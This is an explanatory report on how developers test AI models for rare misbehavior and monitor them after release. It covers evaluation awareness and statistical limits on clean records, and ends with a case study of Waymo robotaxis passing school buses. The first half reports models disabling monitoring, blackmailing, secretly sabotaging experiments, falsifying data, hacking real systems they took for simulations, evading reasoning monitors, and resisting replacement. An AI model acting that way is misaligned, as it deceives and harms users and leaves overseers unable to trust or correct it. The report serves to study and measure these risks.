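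OpenAI applied a similar method to GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 54,218 internal tasks, a monitor flagged 34 actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. The monitor flagged 73 such actions for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside evaluators lack access to such records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using public conversations instead. In tests by Williams and colleagues, estimates from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data.

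Replaying conversations tests a rare behavior only if the situation that calls for it has already occurred. If no agent has ever come across news of its own replacement while working for a user, developers can't learn how an agent would react by replaying past conversations, however many they use. They can look for related cases, such as conversations in which a user told an agent to stop halfway or hand its work to someone else, and replay those separately.

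Failures in real use can also supply new tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures it had observed into tests. The company found that improvement on these tests led to safer behavior when internal use resumed.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it and said it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Most models are less direct, so researchers have to measure awareness in other ways.

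Developers can give a complete transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it comes from a test. This measures whether the model could recognize the test, even if it never considered the question during the original run. Developers can also have a monitor search the model's reasoning for statements that it is in a safety test. A broader measure counts "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2.

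| Source of the tasks | Fresh copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Tests of secret rule-breaking | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The fresh copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as questions phrased like an exam. Some real users test the model informally or bring it their homework, which explains many of the false alarms.

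Evaluation awareness can make a taught behavior look more general than it is. Suppose an agent accepts replacement in 99% of the scenarios it thinks are tests, but in only 80% of the situations it thinks are real. If it recognizes 90% of the developer's scenarios as tests, it will accept replacement in 97% of them. In real use, where it suspects a test only 5% of the time, it will accept replacement 81% of the time. New scenarios with unfamiliar plots won't reveal the difference if the agent recognizes those as tests too.

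Training can also raise the score without improving real behavior. If the same agent had recognized only half of the scenarios as tests before training, it would have scored 89.5%, and the rise to 97% would come entirely from recognizing more tests. Comparing the agent with a control model doesn't rule this out, because training examples that resemble tests may teach the agent to recognize tests in a way the control never learns.

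This is a practical concern with recent models. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had expressed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This suggests that the improvement was real, although a model can recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning.

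Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51% of runs, depending on how long it reasoned. In one of Apollo's scenarios, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model was often aware of being tested and Apollo had little time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

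OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because such tests become more misleading as models improve. Equal scores could hide worse behavior in situations the model treats as real, but they don't prove it. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes two of the three measures in the table less dependable.

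Researchers can suppress a model's evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did in the synthetic honeypots, so that they don't have to rely on what the model writes. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% in the original blackmail scenario.

Suspecting a test does not always improve a model's behavior. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

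### When a model mistakes reality for a test

A model can also do real harm because it thinks it is in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

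Developers therefore can't dismiss bad behavior in a test just because the model knew it was a test. In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute could not tell whether the model would have attacked targets it believed were real. It noted that other companies' models had caused real incidents after wrongly calling parts of their surroundings simulated.

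Training on invented scenarios might contribute to such mistakes if a model learns that strange or dramatic situations are usually fake. An agent that finds real emails about its replacement and an engineer's affair in the same inbox may mistake them for the well-known test. Claude's constitution says the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Developers can check this by running the same scenario with and without hints that it is artificial, in a system with no outside connection, and comparing the results.

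### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes n independent trials without a failure, and let p be its true failure rate. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that fits the record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The table shows what this allows.

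| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

With very few trials, the formula slightly overstates the limit. For the 20 runs per model in the summer 2026 study, the exact limit is 14%, so zero failures is compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks, and none of GPT-6 Astra's actions reached the highest severity level, at which an action belongs to a broader misaligned plan. The same arithmetic applies to distances, such as the retrained Huawei system's 200 kilometers in Shanghai.

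Even this limit is less reliable when the trials are invented, partly because invented trials are seldom independent. If a developer runs 10 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario largely determines what the model does, the 1,000 runs provide little more evidence than 10 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26%, not 0.3%. Slightly reworded versions of the same plot also add little evidence. Retraining a model until it passes a particular set of scenarios weakens the limit too, because the developer has then selected the model for passing them.

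The limit also applies only to situations that look to the model like those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures in 100 synthetic honeypots, which would suggest a failure rate of at most 3%, but the measured rate was 8 to 9% when its evaluation awareness was suppressed. Finally, the limit assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Testing on real conversations avoids some of these problems but still requires enormous samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and it would take 30 million conversations without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million.

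One proposal is to sample more of the risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterward. For example, if a filter could pick out 1% of conversations that contain all the danger, 300,000 trials on those without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 on their failure rate, and 1 in 10 million on the overall rate. This reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of 100, but only if the filter catches every dangerous conversation and the dangerous situation already appears in the records. The second condition can fail because new abilities can create situations that no earlier conversation contains.

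## Checking after release: robotaxis and school buses

Tests before release can't rule out rare failures, so somebody has to keep watching a model once it is in service. In the fall of 2025, for example, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed school buses that were loading or unloading children, often after first slowing or stopping. A bus doing this flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. On an ordinary two-lane road, every U.S. state requires drivers in both directions to stop. Waymo updated its software that November, but the violations continued for months.

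### A change elsewhere in the software

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a conflict between two behaviors. The cars were supposed to wait for school buses, but also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was blocking the bus.

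If this explanation is right, the cars stopped for school buses, but then another reasonable behavior took over at the wrong moment, so a lack of examples of stopping was not the problem. Developers therefore need to test a rare behavior again after every update, even an unrelated one. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that if the failures were new, the millions of safe miles before them are weak evidence about how the cars handle school buses, because different software drove those miles.

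The explanation may not cover every case. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any violations before the August release must have had another cause.

The first case to attract national attention happened in Atlanta on September 22. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, describes it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). An empty Waymo came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. According to Claims Journal (2025), Waymo told reporters that the car had approached from an angle where it could not see the lights or the stop sign. The recall report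 gives a different explanation.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report. It knew of only one incident, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been others.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo was already looking into the problem. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing stopped buses more often, and they found the conflict. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17.

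By its own count, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, when it sent the company a letter on November 20 (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). Five of them came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

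Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. A violation on December 1 is stronger evidence. The district's police chief told FOX Business that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute when the car passed (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*).

NHTSA also pressed Waymo. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), it asked whether the company would pause service at school times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. On December 2 Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, and it filed the recall on December 10. Waymo owns all of these vehicles and had already updated them, so the recall did not change how they drove. But the filing recorded what Waymo thought had gone wrong and the date by which it considered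 the problem fixed, so others could check later incidents against that date.

In December the district also tried to help. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session in a district parking lot, with seven buses from different manufacturers and two Waymo cars. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said his staff did everything Waymo asked and that "another two or three violations" followed.

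Waymo described the session as joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The recordings could help a car recognize the lights on an unfamiliar model of bus. They would help less if the car recognizes the bus, stops, and then decides it is in the way. Reproducing that mistake might take a real street with other traffic. The accounts of the session don't say which problem Waymo was working on, so the later violations don't prove that staging situations is useless.

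On December 19, a Waymo drove through the opposite lane as a child was about to cross the street to a waiting bus. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

One of these violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order companies to do anything, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, a bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students. A Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus.

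The Waymo sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver passed the bus. The worker wrongly answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

In this case the car behaved correctly until a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The car's software had not determined whether the bus was signaling, so better recognition might have made it unnecessary to ask the worker. But retraining the driving policy alone would not stop a remote worker from making the same mistake about another bus. Waymo could also let the car override a worker's "No" when its cameras detect flashing lights, or have a second worker confirm the answer while the car waits.

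Mistakes like this make it harder to judge training from how the cars behave on the road. If a car passes a stopped school bus after an update, the update may have failed, or a person may have told the car to go. In a December 2025 information request, NHTSA had already asked Waymo for video of any remote assistance during each incident and for the criteria that allow a car to pass a stopped bus. The number of other violations that involved a remote worker is not public.

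### Whether the fix helped

Violations continued after the NTSB opened its investigation on January 23. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports one on March 25. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

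This shows that the fix did not end the violations, but they may still have become less frequent. Suppose there were 20 incidents in 10 school weeks before a fix and 30 incidents in 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell by half. A growing fleet would also raise the share of incidents that came after the fix, because more cars meet more buses.

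NHTSA has not released the numbers needed to work this out. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. The Austin figures allow a rough comparison. The number of school weeks in the table is an estimate that excludes holidays.

| Period | Known violations in Austin | School weeks | Violations per week |
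|---|---|---|---|
| Start of school year to November 20, 2025 | 19 | 13 | 1.5 |
| November 21 to mid-January | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Mid-January to the end of March 2026 | At least 1 | 10 | Unknown |
| April to early November 2026 | No citations, according to Waymo | 20 | 0 |

The drop from 1.5 violations a week to 1 could easily be chance. At the old rate, there would be seven or eight violations in five weeks on average, but the probability of five or fewer would still be about 24%. So in January, nobody could have told from this count whether the fix had helped.

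The last row is more encouraging. Waymo said in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". By the rule from the previous section, 20 weeks without a violation would put the rate below about 3/20, or 0.15 a week, at 95% confidence. That is a tenth of the rate in the fall of 2025. So it can be true both that most incidents came after the first fix and that the cars later improved a great deal.

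However, police do not issue a citation for every violation. They issued none for the first violation that Waymo attributed to the defect, which also happened on September 22. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim, but NHTSA's query may show whether it is true.

Waymo says it is "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human ..." and that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Shepardson, 2026). None of the violations in its recall report led to a collision. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure covers all driving, so a car could achieve it and still be worse than people at stopping for school buses.

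Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Checking this against the Austin figures requires knowing what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so perhaps 3,500 between August and mid-January. Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of these. If Waymo's cars also made up 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they broke the law about as often as everyone else, but if they made up 0.07%, Koopman's estimate is about right. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, which would provide the missing number, at least for Waymo's cars.

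Human drivers are poor examples of how to behave around a stopped school bus. Recordings of ordinary traffic in Austin would contain thousands of drivers illegally passing one, including the five who did so on January 12. A model trained on such recordings, whether to drive or to predict other cars, could learn that passing a stopped bus is normal. There is no evidence that this happened at Waymo, but the risk is a reason to check recorded demonstrations against the law before training a model on them.

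### How Waymo trained the fix

Waymo has not said publicly how it taught its cars the new behavior. According to the recall report, the software no longer prioritizes keeping out of a bus's way over waiting for it, and includes other improvements around school buses. Engineers could have achieved this with a fixed rule, with new penalties in RL, or by retraining a model on recorded, staged or simulated encounters. Each method would need different checks, because a fixed rule can fail when the car doesn't recognize the bus, while a retrained model may do well on the buses in its training data and badly on others.

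Waymo also hasn't published the tests that the fix passed. According to the recall report, the company installed the fix "following successful validation", so the tests evidently missed something. It could have been a situation the tests didn't include, a difference between simulated and real streets, or a cause outside the software, such as a remote worker. Without knowing which, other companies can learn that a fix may fail, but not which training method to avoid. Koopman hopes the NTSB's final report, which he expects to take one to two years, will make such lessons available to the whole industry.

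### Other recalls in 2026

Waymo's cars also had trouble with flooded roads and construction zones. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads. In February, Waymo had presented a flooded street as an example of the scenes its world model could generate. Being able to generate a scene evidently doesn't guarantee that the cars can handle a similar one, and Waymo has not said whether the cars had practiced in such scenes.

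The second problem led to the recall that Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, and NHTSA says they could also continue through a closed freeway construction zone at speed.

In both cases, Waymo restricted its service before it had a permanent fix. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20 because of the standing water, and later limited freeway driving because of the construction zones. Such restrictions protect people without depending on new training, and they give developers time to test the fix. In Austin, Waymo declined to make a similar change for school hours. Koopman suggests that it could also have put safety drivers back in the cars, or avoided stopped buses by using the bus-tracking data that some districts offer.

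### What made the failure visible

Waymo's own monitoring caught the problem. It recorded the September 22 violation without any citation, and its engineers noticed the rising rate within weeks. But the company also told the district that updates were in place to resolve the issue, and the district's cameras showed otherwise. Austin had equipped all 519 of its buses with cameras in 2024 to catch human drivers. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because of these cameras, while in Atlanta somebody had to be watching at the right moment. Other cities without cameras may have had violations that no one recorded.

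The cameras were in place before and after the fix, so the district could compare violations counted the same way in both periods. A company that starts counting only after a complaint has no earlier rate to compare with. If a company changes what it counts, for example from all violations to citations, the rate can fall even if the cars drive the same way.

The district could show that the violations continued, but it couldn't find out why. NHTSA had the legal power to demand an explanation, and in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) it asked for the reasons behind the car's decision in each violation, the software version in the car, and video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until 30 seconds after it. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020 and every related test or simulation. A company that doesn't answer fully can face fines of up to $27,874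 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

Recall rules date from a time when a remedy was a new part that a company could install once. Software changes constantly, and a later release can undo an earlier fix or add to it. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that Waymo welcomes further discussion of how recalls should work for robotaxis. One practical step would be to report violations by software version, along with the number of school buses that vehicles running each version encountered.

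The developer of an AI agent would have to build the equivalent of the bus cameras. To find out whether the agent accepts being replaced, the developer could log every real handover in a system that the agent can't alter, and have people who did not train the agent review the logs. The logs should include handovers that went well, and should start before any new training and continue through each update. Handovers may be so rare that even a year of records provides little evidence, but a single clear failure would show that the training had not fully worked.
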